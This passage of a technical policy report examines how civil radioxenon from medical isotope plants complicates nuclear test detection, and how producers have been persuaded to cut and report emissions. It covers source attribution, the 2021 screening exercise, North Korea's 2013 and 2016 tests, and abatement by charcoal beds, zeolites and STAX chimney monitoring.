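The distributions also help interpret the absence of an isotope. Kalinowski and colleagues combined the release rates at Fleurus with the typical dilution at different distances to calculate which of the four isotopes should be detectable at each station. If one of those isotopes is missing, Fleurus is a less likely source.

*Noble Gas Anomaly Detection Methods Considering Civilian Backgrounds* (Sarathi, Eslinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for unusual samples based on the idea of a plausible range. The IDC's levels are based only on the station's history, while the new method, developed mainly at PNNL, checks whether typical emissions from known civil facilities could plausibly have caused the detection.

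For example, one of the isotope plants in the earlier comparison released an average of 1.37 trillion becquerels a day, and more than 10.8 trillion only 5% of the time. With a dilution factor of 0.3, these rates would produce concentrations of 0.4 and 3.2 mBq/m³ at a station. The plant could therefore easily explain a reading of 2 mBq/m³. A reading of 10 mBq/m³ would require a release of 33 trillion becquerels a day, about three times a rate the plant seldom exceeds, so the analyst would look for another source.

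On a different day, the wind might come from the open ocean, and the dilution factor for the same plant might be only 0.001. The plant would then have to release 400 trillion becquerels a day to produce a reading of even 0.4 mBq/m³. The IDC might class this sample as Level B because the station often records such amounts, even though no known plant explains it. Sarathi and colleagues consider their method promising for samples like this and for adding context to those above the historical threshold.

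The method has the same weakness as subtraction because it also depends on the dilution factor. If the true factor were 1.5 instead of 0.3, a release of only 6.7 trillion becquerels a day would explain the reading of 10 mBq/m³, and that is within the plant's usual range. An unlisted source would cause false alarms, and a nuclear test could be mistaken for a civilian release if its plume arrived together with gas from a plant. The 2025 abstract gives no rates for either error, so it is too early to say whether the method should change how the IDC sorts samples.

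Attribution can work well in a region with good data. *Analysis of Measurements from an Array of Radioxenon Samplers* (Goodwin, Chester and colleagues, 2026) combined several kinds of transport modelling with stack data to study detections near the Hartlepool nuclear power station in England. It linked most detections to one or more possible sources. Most of the detections were associated with Fleurus, some 600 kilometres away.

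### Linking samples to one event

A single release can appear in several samples. In 2020–2022, 428 of the 531 Takasaki samples with xenon-133 came directly before or after another detection. Analyzing such detections together as one event avoids repeated work and narrows down the source far better than analyzing each sample alone. But a run of detections may also come from several plants, or from one that releases gas continuously.

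Analysts can first check whether the samples could have a common origin. They run the transport model backward from each one and look for places and times from which a release could have reached all of them. *Coincidence source localization by backward atmospheric transport modelling* (Ross, Brander and Hupe, 2026) applies this approach to a series of detections at Takasaki.

If the samples contain two or more isotopes, their ratios provide another check. Suppose one sample has a xenon-133m/xenon-133 ratio of 0.040. Two days later, the ratio in gas from the same release should have fallen to about 0.028 if the xenon has separated from its parent iodine. A later sample with a ratio of 0.060 would have to come from a different source or include some fresh gas.

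Samples with no detectable xenon also help locate a source. Suppose a station measures 1.0 mBq/m³ and the backward run leaves two possible sites. The dilution factors, in mBq/m³ per trillion becquerels released, are 0.5 for the first site and 0.1 for the second, so the first would have had to release 2 trillion becquerels and the second 10 trillion. A second station, able to detect 0.2 mBq/m³, found nothing. If its dilution factors are 0.05 and 0.08, the first site would have caused 0.1 mBq/m³ there and the second 0.8, which the station should have detected. The second site is therefore unlikely, though an error in the modeled wind could explain why the second station detected nothing.

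In *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test* (2018), De Meutter, Camps and colleagues used 57 observations this way, including non-detections, from four stations over 11 days in April 2013. They note that the civil contribution to each sample is hard to estimate, especially if some civil sources in the region are unknown.

Bayesian methods extend this comparison to thousands of possible releases, each with its own place, time, duration and amount. For each release, a program calculates what every station should have measured, and it gives more weight to releases that fit the data. *Bayesian Inference for Source Reconstruction* applies such a method to emissions from Chalk River, a source whose location is known, using measurements from a very small part of the IMS.

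The same calculation can also estimate the civil background. In *Impact of Nuisance Background on Source Location*, Eslinger, Sarathi and colleagues (2025) tested a program that estimates the releases of two known plants while it searches for an explosion. They simulated 384 explosions and a network of 84 samplers. Each explosion released one ten-thousandth of its xenon-133, either at once or after 6 or 30 hours. In 130 cases, the explosion alone would not have produced any detections.

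The explosion had to add at least 1 to 5 mBq/m³ to one sample to overcome most of the interference from the two plants. This could be much less than the plants added, which was up to 28 mBq/m³. With only eight samplers, the explosion had to add about 5 mBq/m³. The estimated locations also became much less accurate, and the estimated releases were too large.

The largest source of error was the weather. Eslinger and colleagues created the samples with one set of weather data, on a 900-metre grid, and searched for the source with another, on a 3-kilometre grid. This made the test more realistic than using the same data for both steps. In other respects the test was easier than real monitoring, because the program was given the locations of both plants and the simulated network had more than twice as many samplers as the 40 xenon stations planned for the whole world.

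A seismic record can make the search much easier because it gives a place and a time. The analyst can run the model forward from that place and check whether gas released at or after that time could have reached the stations when they detected xenon. A match supports a link between the seismic event and the xenon, but a release from a civil plant upwind may explain the detection just as well. The aims of the November 2026 workshop included better ways of combining seismic, sound and radionuclide data and clearer estimates of the models' uncertainty. The CTBTO also asked participants whether machine learning could realistically replace physical models for the calculations that need the most computing power.

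## How well explosions are found despite the background

Analysts can raise a false alarm over gas from a plant or overlook an explosion. In simulations, most overlooked explosions send no detectable xenon to any station. Civil xenon hides fewer explosions, mainly near a few badly affected stations, but it also makes it very hard to conclude that no explosion occurred.

### The 2021 screening exercise

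The fullest test of the whole procedure ran from December 2021 to October 2022, with ten organizations from seven countries. Schoemaker, Kusmierczyk-Michulec and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing the Support to the Radionuclide Monitoring Verification Technology of the CTBT*, describe it as the first to combine transport modelling with statistical analysis of radionuclide data. The organizers took real xenon measurements from 23 IMS stations in 2014 and added the signals of simulated one-kilotonne explosions. They placed these at 53 locations and eight different times, which made 424 scenarios. Maurer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *1st Nuclear Explosion Signal Screening Open Inter-Comparison Exercise 2021*, give the assumed releases, shown here in trillions of becquerels:

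| | Underground | Underwater |
|---|---|---|
| Number of explosions | 136 | 288 |
| Share of xenon released | 10%, after 24 hours | 0.92%, at once |
| Xenon-133 | 776 | 0.325 |
| Xenon-133m | 65 | 2.3 |
| Xenon-131m | 0.35 | 0.0002 |
| Xenon-135 | 5,840 | 175 |

An underwater explosion released about 2,400 times less xenon-133 than an underground one. A smaller share of the gas escaped, and it escaped before much iodine-133 had decayed into xenon-133.

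In 72% of the scenarios (about 305), the explosion did not add enough xenon-133 to any sample to cross the decision threshold, so no screening method could have found it from its xenon-133. There were fewer underwater explosions than this, so at least 15 or so of the missed explosions were underground. The network has grown since 2014, which should help, but a real underground test may also leak far less than 10% of its xenon.

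The exercise had three levels of difficulty. At the first, participants only predicted the civil xenon at each station. The organizers then raised an alarm whenever a sample exceeded a chosen percentile of the station's values, first using the measured concentrations and then using what remained after subtracting the prediction. They scored the result with the Youden index:

*J* = share of explosion samples flagged − share of other samples flagged

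A perfect method scores 1 on the index, and one that flags samples at random scores 0. The median for xenon-133 over 12 submissions was 0.48. Maurer and colleagues mostly report the index instead of the detection and false alarm rates behind it. Those rates matter because a score of 0.48 could mean finding 53% of the explosion samples with 5% false alarms, or 90% with 42%, and a monitoring centre could hardly work with a false alarm rate of 42%.

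The score fell to 0.13 when the organizers also counted samples in which the explosion had added some xenon, but less than the decision threshold. The higher score is the fairer measure of the screening method, because so little added xenon would be undetectable even in clean air. However, analysts do not know in advance how much of the xenon in a real sample came from an explosion, so these mixed samples make it harder to set a threshold and to interpret isotope ratios.

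Subtracting the predicted background improved the xenon-133 results by at most 15% and did not noticeably help with the other three isotopes, for which the participants' predictions were poor. The weather models probably did not cause the poor predictions, since they treat all four isotopes alike except for their half-lives. Maurer and colleagues attribute them to incomplete emissions data and weak measurements. About 347 of 657 samples per participant were above the detection limit for xenon-133, compared with only 4 to 31 of 221 to 296 samples for each of the other isotopes.

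### Ratios, alarms and locations in the exercise

The organizers also tested whether isotope ratios could identify the explosions. For underground explosions, the four-isotope plot worked perfectly, even with the civil background included. However, the IDC's screening flags failed to pick out the explosions in samples with only two isotopes.

The assumed releases explain why. The underground gas had a xenon-133m/xenon-133 ratio of 0.08 when it escaped, below the flag's limit of 0.3. Its xenon-135/xenon-133 ratio was 7.5, which falls below the limit of 5 in about six hours. The underwater gas started with a xenon-133m/xenon-133 ratio of about 7 and would stay above 0.3 for more than a week. The xenon-133m/xenon-133 flag had some skill for underwater explosions, but few of them produced a signal strong enough to apply it.

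At the second level, participants used their own methods, including fixed thresholds, weather models, statistical regression and machine learning. The best scores were:

| Isotope | Best *J* | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-133 | 0.61 | Threshold on the concentration |
| Xenon-133m | 0.73 | Used isotope ratios |
| Xenon-131m | 0.97 | Used isotope ratios |
| Xenon-135 | 0.84 | Used isotope ratios |

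False-alarm rates were mostly below 5%. If the rate for the best xenon-133 result was also below 5%, the method found between 61% and 66% of the explosion samples. Lower false-alarm rates generally came with more missed explosion samples.

Even a low false-alarm rate per sample can produce a false alarm in almost every investigation. If an analyst searches 300 ordinary samples for signs of an explosion, and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, the analyst will get at least one 95% of the time. The organizers included 103 scenarios with no explosion, and only one participant dismissed them. That participant also dismissed many real explosions. A government asking whether a test took place needs the error rate for the whole search, which is much higher than the rate for a single sample.

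At this level, participants dated the explosions correctly in only a few percent of cases, though they did not know how the simulated gas had been released. At the third level, they tried to locate eight selected explosions. Bayesian methods did fairly well if the participants had picked the right samples, but the probable source regions were often several hundred kilometres across and sometimes about 2,500 kilometres. The size of the xenon-133 release was easier to estimate.

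Maurer and colleagues conclude that analysts need better emissions data for the other three isotopes. Since complete data may never be available, they suggest using machine learning to spot anomalies and adjusting transport models to match the stations' measurements. They expect newer equipment to produce more samples with all four isotopes, which would let analysts use the one ratio test that worked perfectly.

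### The chance of detecting a release anywhere on Earth

A 2014 network and two kinds of explosion can't show how detection depends on the size of a release. Eslinger and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Environmental Backgrounds on Atmospheric Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions*, covered a much wider range. They simulated three-hour releases from nearly 259,000 places, eight times a day for a year, and followed the gas for ten days. A release counted as detected if at least one sample anywhere exceeded its detection limit. The global detection probability is an average weighted by area:

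*D* = (*A*₁*P*₁ + *A*₂*P*₂ + …) / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + …)

*A* is the area of a region and *P* is the share of releases from it that the network detects.

To include the civil background, Eslinger and colleagues replaced each station's detection limit with an anomaly threshold, the higher of the detection limit and the 95th percentile of the modelled civil concentration. This differs from the IDC's abnormal threshold, which comes from the station's measurements and uses quartiles. The table gives the results for xenon-133. Its percentages for the anomaly threshold are calculated from the reductions they report. They used 39 and 79 stations instead of 40 and 80 because one station has no coordinates in the treaty.

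| Release (trillion becquerels) | 39 stations, detection limit | 39 stations, anomaly threshold | 79 stations, detection limit | 79 stations, anomaly threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5% | 14% | 10% |
| 10 | 27% | 20% | 45% | 37% |
| 100 | 59% | 49% | 77% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 67% | 84% | 82% |

A release of 10 trillion becquerels of xenon-133 corresponds roughly to a fission explosion of one tonne of TNT equivalent in the open air. With the 39 xenon stations now planned or in place and the anomaly threshold applied, the chance of detecting such a release is about 20%. The study's headline figure of about 45% assumes xenon equipment at all 79 sites and leaves out the background.

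For particles, the overall figure is about 75%, while the detailed results are 68% for barium-140 and 73% for iodine-131, again with 79 stations. These figures matter mainly for atmospheric explosions, because barium seldom escapes from underground ones.

The comparison with one tonne does not mean that the network has a 45% chance of detecting a one-tonne underground test. By the study's estimates, a one-kilotonne underground explosion that leaks 1% of its xenon-133 after three days releases about 100 trillion becquerels, so a 0.1% leak releases about 10 trillion. Many tests leak nothing measurable. At Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, monitors recorded xenon from just over 40% of underground tests, using equipment much closer to the explosions than most IMS stations would be.

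The background removes a larger share of detections when the release is small. For a release of 100 trillion becquerels and 39 stations, the anomaly threshold reduces the chance of any detection by a sixth, but it reduces the average number of detecting stations by a third, from 1.08 to about 0.72. An analyst has much less evidence for finding the source when only one station detects the release.

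The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of ordinary concentrations, so 5% of ordinary samples exceed it. With 79 stations each taking two samples a day, this could produce up to about eight false alarms a day. Raising the threshold would reduce this number but miss more releases.

Detection varies widely by region, which the global averages do not show. It is poorest near the equator, and civil xenon affects some stations far more than others. At Stockholm, the modelled threshold is 8.3 mBq/m³, about 40 times the detection limit. At the worst-affected station, it is 50 mBq/m³, or 100 times the limit. Miley and Eslinger (2023), in *Impact of Industrial Nuclear Emissions on Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, likewise found good global coverage but a background that "vastly reduces the value of individual stations".

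Eslinger and Miley (2022), in *Projected Network Performance for Next-Generation Xenon Monitoring Systems*, calculated that newer equipment would raise the probability of detecting a release of 10 trillion becquerels from 37% to 52% with 79 stations. For 300 trillion becquerels and 39 stations, the probability would rise from 60% to 70%. The additional evidence from each release may matter more than the higher detection probability. Eslinger, Miley and colleagues (2022), in *Projected Network Performance for Multiple Isotopes using Next-Generation Xenon Monitoring Systems*, expect roughly twice as many samples to detect each release. In some scenarios, they also expect a chance of about 50% of detecting xenon-133m or xenon-131m, which was decisive in the best real case so far.

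### North Korea's 2013 test

North Korea announced its third nuclear test on 12 February 2013. Ninety-four seismic stations recorded the explosion, and member states had the first data in little more than an hour, according to the CTBTO (2013). Detecting the xenon took much longer. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea* reports that the agency examined data from stations in and around Japan for three weeks and found nothing significant. Between 7 and 9 April, three samples at Takasaki, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site, contained both xenon-133 and xenon-131m. Two samples from Ussuriysk in Russia followed on 12 and 13 April.

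The CTBTO concluded from the isotope ratio that the fission had happened more than 50 days before the detection, which agrees well with the test 55 days before. However, the ratio gives only a range of possible ages. For example, one Takasaki sample had a xenon-133/xenon-131m ratio of about 5. Half-lives and fission yields give an age of about 52 days if the xenon stayed with its iodine until shortly before it was detected, but about 84 days if the two separated a day after the explosion.

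The ratio could not rule out a reactor either. Gas from a power reactor that has run for a long time starts with a ratio of about 200, which falls to 5 in about seven weeks if the gas is separated from its iodine. When the CTBTO announced the detection on 23 April, Mika Nikkinen, one of its radionuclide experts, said the organization was still eliminating other possible sources. A reactor could have produced the gas "under certain specific conditions", but the CTBTO had no information about such a release.

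Ringbom and colleagues (2014), in *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System*, made the main case for attributing the detections to the test. The observations were unique in the history of both stations, and the isotope ratios and transport modelling both fitted gas from the explosion escaping seven weeks later. The researchers needed more than one release to explain all the samples, and they could not tell from the ratios whether the bomb had used uranium or plutonium.

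Later modelling showed that civil xenon can interfere with a search for the source. *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test* found two likely regions, one around the North Korean test site and another near the border between China and Mongolia. The second region was more likely when De Meutter, Camps and colleagues gave more weight to faint readings, and the test site was more likely when they gave more weight to strong ones. They attribute the second region at least partly to the civil background. A search using only xenon-131m, which has fewer civil sources, found only the region around the test site.

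This makes a release from the test site the best explanation, but it does not fully exclude civil sources. Goodwin, Britton and Davies (2021), in *A Consideration of Radioxenon Detections Around the Korean Peninsula*, examined two Chinese isotope plants and North Korea's own reactor at Yongbyon. In one simulation, plumes from the reactor and the test site had merged by the time they reached Takasaki. An earlier study, which left out Yongbyon, had found that the test site's plume usually stays distinct from those of other sources. Wind direction alone may therefore not distinguish a North Korean test from a release by the Yongbyon reactor. The attribution depends on the unusual pair of isotopes, their ratio and a seismic event with a known time and place.

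### The weaker case of 2016

North Korea's next test, on 6 January 2016, produced much less radionuclide evidence. Takasaki recorded raised xenon-133 in five consecutive samples about six weeks later, but no other xenon isotope. In 2015, the station had recorded six episodes above 1 mBq/m³ that nobody could link to North Korea, so a high reading alone was weak evidence of a test.

De Meutter, Camps and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test using long-range atmospheric transport*, compared a civil source with the test site as explanations for the data. They allowed a civil source to release up to 1 trillion becquerels a day and found no location where a single source could account for the data. When they allowed the test site to release up to 10 trillion a day, the model fitted well. Their best estimate of the total release was about 7 trillion becquerels.

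This comparison depends heavily on the lower limit for civil sources. With the higher limit, the places that fitted formed a band from North Korea through northeastern China and along the Mongolian border into Russia. De Meutter and colleagues knew of no civil source in that area that could release so much. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on the list of plants being complete and on none of them having an unusually large release. At least one isotope plant sometimes releases more than 10 trillion becquerels in a day.

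The absence of detected xenon-131m was consistent with a test, because the model predicted only 0.02 to 0.24 mBq/m³ in the five samples, below the station's detection limit for each. But without a second isotope, De Meutter and colleagues had no ratio to date the gas. They could not exclude a civil source near Takasaki, though they considered one unlikely because the high readings continued over five samples.

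North Korea's other tests suggest that radionuclide monitoring usually provides even less information. The CTBTO recorded traces of xenon-133 after the 2006 test but none after the 2009 test, although seismic stations detected both explosions.

### Whether a plant could hide a small test

Civil xenon could hide a small test, but judging by the global figures, it is rarely the main reason a release goes unnoticed. With 39 stations, 41% of releases of 100 trillion becquerels produce no sample above the detection limit, and the background hides roughly another 10%. For releases of 1 trillion becquerels, about 93% produce no such sample, and the background hides only another 2%. Better knowledge of plant emissions would not help detect releases that produce no sample above the limit.

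The problem is much more serious near a large isotope plant. At the worst-affected station, a plume that adds 5 mBq/m³ contributes ten times the detection limit but only a tenth of the anomaly threshold, so an analyst relying on concentration alone would have no reason to look at it. Eslinger and colleagues write that the xenon-133 detected after North Korea's 2013 test would have been indistinguishable from background without the xenon-131m that came with it.

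Measuring a second xenon isotope does not always identify an explosion, because old xenon-131m from a plant can mix with a bomb's gas and move the sample to the civil side of the four-isotope plot. Detecting radioactive particles as well as xenon provides another check. In *Examining the Potential for Detecting Simultaneous Noble Gas and Aerosol Samples*, Eslinger, Burnett and colleagues (2024) estimate a 15% to 86% chance of detecting at least one particle isotope and one xenon isotope from the same release, depending mainly on the size of the release. The chance for a well-sealed test would be at the low end of that range or below it.

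A state that tried to hide a test's xenon behind a plant's emissions would take a considerable risk. It could choose a site near a plant, but it could not control the wind or be sure when the gas would leak. After North Korea's 2013 test, the main release came weeks after the explosion. With a delay like that, the plant might have stopped production by the time the gas escaped, or the wind might carry the gas to a station with little civil xenon. The plant's emissions also would not hide the seismic signal. Sealing the explosion tightly would be a more dependable way to avoid a xenon detection, and it would work far from any plant.

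### The accusations against China

This limits how much xenon can help resolve the current dispute over Chinese testing. *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (Political Wire, September 2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the United States was holding quiet talks with China amid doubts about its compliance with the test ban. *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, an analysis by Rombach and Wirth from a German foreign policy institute, treats the accusation against China as unconfirmed.

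On 30 September, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the kind of secret testing that China is alleged to be conducting. A decoupled test takes place in a large underground cavity, which weakens the shaking that seismic stations record.

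Xenon would be especially valuable after such a test, because the seismic evidence may be too weak to show that an explosion took place, let alone a nuclear one. But failing to detect xenon would not rule out a Chinese test. If a small test leaked 10 trillion becquerels of xenon-133, a network of 39 stations would miss it about four times out of five at the anomaly threshold, and a sealed cavity might leak nothing. A detection would not be conclusive either, because civil sources often affect stations in China. Three of the ten particle stations that record iodine-131 most often are there, as are two of the 12 stations most affected by civil xenon-133. Without a clear seismic event to give a time and place, analysts would have to use the xenon alone to rule out the region's isotope plants and reactors.

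## Getting isotope plants to emit less and report their emissions

The test-ban treaty does not require isotope plants to limit their xenon emissions or report their releases. Monitors have therefore had to persuade producers to do both, and since 2009 the two sides have agreed on an emissions target, a pledge and a way to share chimney measurements. Producers have made more progress on sharing data than on cutting emissions. Several plants now send detailed data, but published estimates of emissions from the main plants are tens to thousands of times the target.

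### Bringing producers and monitors together

The Workshop on Signatures of Medical Isotope Production first met in 2009, soon after researchers had traced most of the background to isotope plants. About 70 representatives of established and prospective producers from 24 countries, including China and South Africa, came to the fourth workshop in Vienna in 2013. After the fifth, the organizers changed "Medical" to "Man-made" because, as Bowyer explains, many other kinds of source also contribute to the background. The sixth, in Bariloche, Argentina, drew 81 participants from 27 countries, according to Nassif's *Harvesting Results from Intensified Cooperation* (2017). More than 100 scientists attended the ninth, in Santiago, Chile, in December 2023.

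Producers learned that a legal and harmless release could interfere with nuclear test monitoring thousands of kilometres away, and monitoring experts learned how the plants work. For example, *Reduction of radioxenon emissions from radiopharmaceutical facilities*, a pilot study at the Fleurus plant, examined each step of production to find where xenon could escape and in what isotopic mixture.

### A target of 5 billion becquerels a day

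The producers asked how much a plant could release without noticeably affecting the network. In *Maximum Reasonable Radioxenon Releases from Medical Isotope Production Facilities*, Bowyer, Kephart and colleagues (2013) proposed a maximum of 5 billion becquerels a day. They sought a figure that would have minimal impact on the stations and that a large producer could achieve in normal operation. Bowyer later wrote that the network could on average detect releases of 1 to 10 billion becquerels a day in most circumstances, and that 5 billion became the community's rule of thumb.

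A nearby station may still detect xenon from a plant that meets the target. A release of 5 billion becquerels would produce a reading of 0.1 mBq/m³ if the dilution factor were 20 mBq/m³ per trillion becquerels. The invented isotope plant in the earlier modelling example had factors of only 0.1 and 0.6, so the xenon reaching the station from such a release would be far too little to detect.

The target applies to each plant, whatever its output, so the permitted total grows with every new plant. But if all 13 isotope facilities in the 2014 inventory released exactly 5 billion becquerels a day, they would emit about 24 trillion a year, compared with the inventory's 42,000 trillion. Power reactors, at 450 trillion, would then be the main source of xenon-133.

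The next table converts the estimates given earlier for four plants into daily averages.

| Plant | Xenon-133 per day (billion becquerels) | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Serpong, Indonesia | 170–990 | 33–200 |
| Lucas Heights, Australia | 1,900 | 370 |
| Chalk River, Canada, in 2014 | 21,400 | 4,300 |
| Pelindaba, South Africa | 33,000–68,000 | 6,600–14,000 |

More than a decade later, the gap looks much the same. *Abatement Case Study*, a PNNL report by Doll, Hayes and colleagues (2024), gives a typical range for releases of 2 billion to 11,000 billion becquerels a day. The low end is below the target, which supports the claim that the target is achievable, but a small producer might release that little simply because it makes little molybdenum. The high end is 2,200 times the target, and Pelindaba's releases would be well above that if the estimate for the plant is right.

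### A pledge without a number

The Institute for Radioelements, which runs the Fleurus plant, signed the first pledge to cooperate with the CTBTO in June 2013. Four more producers signed that November. The CTBTO's *Breakthrough in mitigating radioxenon emissions* (2013) lists the main terms. Producers promise to minimize releases "as far as reasonably practicable", to explore ways of sharing their xenon measurements, and to provide information on request when it would help explain a detection. In return, the CTBTO offers technical support, public recognition and help clarifying high readings.

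The pledge's published terms contain no numerical limit, deadline, inspection or penalty. Participants in the November 2013 workshop concluded that the network operates well with emissions of up to 5 billion becquerels a day, but a producer can sign the pledge and still emit far more. Nobody has the job of deciding whether a further reduction would have been "reasonably practicable".

The list of signatories also looks stronger than it was. By mid-2014 there were six:

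| Signatory | Situation when it signed |
|---|---|
| Institute for Radioelements, Belgium | Producing by fission |
| ANSTO, Australia | Producing by fission |
| PT Batan Teknologi (later PT INUKI), Indonesia | Producing by fission |
| Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute | Planning a new plant |
| Coquí RadioPharmaceuticals, United States | Planning a new plant |
| NorthStar Medical Radioisotopes, United States | Developing a process without fission |

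Only three of the original six companies had an isotope plant whose xenon emissions they could reduce. The operators of Chalk River and Pelindaba, the two strongest sources, were not among them. CTBTO's *Mitigating Effects of Xenon Emissions* (2015) reports that by the end of the May 2015 workshop, ten companies had promised to reduce or eliminate their emissions and share data, but it names only the original six.

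Governments have supported the effort without making it compulsory. In a joint statement printed in CTBTO's *NPT Review Conference* (2015), China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States said that all states should engage with the producers in their regions and reduce emissions "where it is possible", but also called a secure supply of medical isotopes "of utmost importance". One aim of an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) research project that ended in November 2020 was to set internationally accepted targets for selected gases (IAEA, *Sharing and Developing Protocols to Further Minimize Radioactive Gaseous Releases*). In 2024 Doll and colleagues still described the 5 billion figure as voluntary.

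### Holding the gas until it decays

The simplest way to reduce emissions is to delay them. A plant can't wait weeks to dissolve its targets, but it can hold the gas that comes off afterwards. Xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.24 days, so 30 days is about 5.7 half-lives, and 2^(−5.7) leaves about 2% of the activity. The other isotopes decay at their own rates:

| Isotope | Left after 30 days | Left after 80 days |
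|---|---|---|
| Xenon-133 | 1.9% | 0.0025% |
| Xenon-131m | 17% | 0.9% |
| Xenon-133m | 0.008% | practically none |
| Xenon-135 | practically none | practically none |

A plant that releases 1,000 billion becquerels of xenon-133 a day would still release 19 billion a day if it delayed each release by 30 days. It would need a 40-day delay to get down to 5 billion a day.

A 30-day delay also raises the ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133 about ninefold. Old xenon-131m can make xenon from an explosion look like civilian emissions, so a target for xenon-133 alone is not enough. The delay still helps monitoring stations, however, because it cuts the amount of xenon-131m by more than four-fifths.

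Some plants store the gas in tanks while the xenon decays. Others pass it through beds of charcoal, where xenon atoms repeatedly stick to the surface and come loose, so they travel much more slowly than the air. Twice as much charcoal holds the xenon for about twice as long. Because decay is exponential, doubling the delay squares the surviving share. If one set of beds lets through 1% of the xenon, two sets let through 0.01%.

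The clearest performance figures come from Doll and colleagues' computer model of a hypothetical plant, which sends 200,000 billion becquerels of xenon-133 a day into eight beds of about five tonnes of charcoal each. At room temperature the beds delay the xenon by about 35 days, and 1,300 billion becquerels a day still leave the chimney. That release would satisfy the plant's health and safety regulator but is 260 times the monitoring target.

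One remedy is to add eight beds, for a total of sixteen, at a cost of about $7.3 million. Doll and colleagues estimate that this would delay the xenon by 70 days and bring the release below the target of 5 billion becquerels a day, but 70 days of decay would still leave about 19 billion. Reaching the target would take about 80 days. Sixteen beds would just achieve that if each held the xenon for five days, as the producer expects, rather than the 4.4 days in the model.

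The alternative is to cool the eight existing beds, since xenon clings to cold charcoal for longer.

| Temperature around the beds | Xenon-133 released per day (billion becquerels) |
|---|---|
| 21°C | 1,300 |
| 0°C | 28 |
| −6°C | 5 |
| −20°C | 0.018 |

Cooling the charcoal to −6°C would cost an estimated $272,000, less than 4% of the price of the extra beds. That estimate leaves out electricity, maintenance and a dryer that the plant would probably need to stop water freezing in the charcoal. The decaying xenon produces about 1,400 watts of heat, most of it in the first bed, so that bed needs the most cooling.

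Both estimates are for plants built with the equipment from the start. In a working plant, the vault may be inaccessible and short of space, and changes may need a regulator's approval. Doll and colleagues expect a retrofit to cost much more but give no figure. Their results therefore make a good case for cold beds in new plants, but the case for retrofitting old plants is much less certain.

### Better traps and production without fission

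Silver-exchanged zeolites, which are porous materials containing silver, can hold more xenon than the same amount of charcoal. The Belgian nuclear research centre SCK CEN developed a small trap for isotope plants under a CTBTO contract with European Union funding. The trap succeeded in the laboratory, and industrial tests were due to begin in June 2015. The Institute for Radioelements planned to try the new material.

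Gueibe, Rutten and colleagues (2022), in *Application of silver-exchanged zeolite for radioxenon mitigation*, compared several of these materials with charcoal under conditions similar to those in a plant. They studied the most promising one, Ag-ETS-10, in more detail, varying the temperature, moisture, gas flow and amount of xenon. Ag-ETS-10 costs far more than charcoal, so a plant would have to drive off the xenon and reuse the material many times. The researchers therefore also tested how well it withstood repeated use and gamma radiation. These tests of the material do not establish how much a working plant would cut its releases or at what cost.

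Plants need to trap iodine as well as xenon, because iodine that escapes decays into xenon on its way to a monitoring station. *Abatement of Xenon and Iodine Emissions from Medical Isotope Production Facilities* (Doll, Sorensen and colleagues, 2014) therefore covers both.

Producers can make molybdenum-99 without splitting uranium, and therefore without producing radioactive xenon. A reactor can add a neutron to stable molybdenum-98, or an accelerator can knock one out of molybdenum-100. But the product is mixed with a large amount of ordinary molybdenum that producers cannot remove chemically, so a given weight contains much less molybdenum-99.

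When NorthStar signed the pledge, it was pursuing two ways to make molybdenum-99 without uranium or fission, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *NorthStar Medical Radioisotopes Signs Pledge* (2014). At the time, nearly all molybdenum-99 came from fission. A new process reduces global xenon emissions only if it replaces production at plants that release xenon, so NorthStar's pledge of zero emissions did not by itself lower the total.

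### Detectors in the chimneys

If a plant keeps releasing xenon, monitors can at least record when and how much. Plants' existing monitors are often too crude for this because they are designed to detect releases large enough to matter for health. According to Hoffman and Berg, the standard instrument at Chalk River sorted gamma rays into four broad energy bands. One band, from 120 to 300 keV, contained the main gamma rays of xenon-131m, xenon-133m and xenon-135. The site later added a germanium detector that could distinguish the three isotopes.

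After the 2015 workshop, the CTBTO agreed to accept chimney data on an experimental basis. *Source Term Analysis of Xenon (STAX)* (Friese, Metz and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Belgian, Australian and Indonesian producers uploaded sample files. STAX then became a larger project to install the same kind of detector in many plants. PNNL leads it in partnership with the US State Department, Defense Department and National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

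Friese (2018), in *Hardware and Software Guidelines for the STAX Project*, sets out how the system should work. A pump draws a small stream of air from the chimney through filters that remove particles and iodine. The air then enters a chamber beside a germanium detector, behind at least five centimetres of lead. The software works out the concentration of each isotope and multiplies it by the air flow in the chimney:

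release per second = concentration × chimney air flow

With a flow of 10 cubic metres a second, for instance, the target of 5 billion becquerels a day corresponds to about 5,800 becquerels per cubic metre. That is nearly 60 million times the 0.1 millibecquerels per cubic metre that a monitoring station can detect, so measuring a release at the source is fairly easy. The system has to measure releases from about 1 billion to 10,000 billion becquerels a day. Chalk River's average in 2014 would have exceeded that range.

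Each plant sends an encrypted report once a day with 96 estimates of its emissions, one for every 15 minutes. It also sends the spectra so that other analysts can check the calculation. Every two hours, it sends a file on the condition of the equipment, which helps analysts distinguish a plant that released nothing from a detector that stopped working.

The data go to a central database separate from the IDC's. Each plant decides who may see its data, under an agreement with the project. Approved users can receive the data almost immediately or request data from a particular period. Friese's long-term aim was to feed the data into the IDC's own processing if the experiment succeeded.

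Confidentiality matters because a record of this kind could show competitors and customers when a plant dissolved its targets and roughly how much it processed. The secrecy probably makes producers more willing to take part, but it also prevents most governments from checking an analysis based on the data. In 2023 Metz and colleagues listed national data centres and experts who were developing tools to use the data. They came from eight countries, a minority of the treaty's signatories: Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Palau, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

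### STAX after seven years

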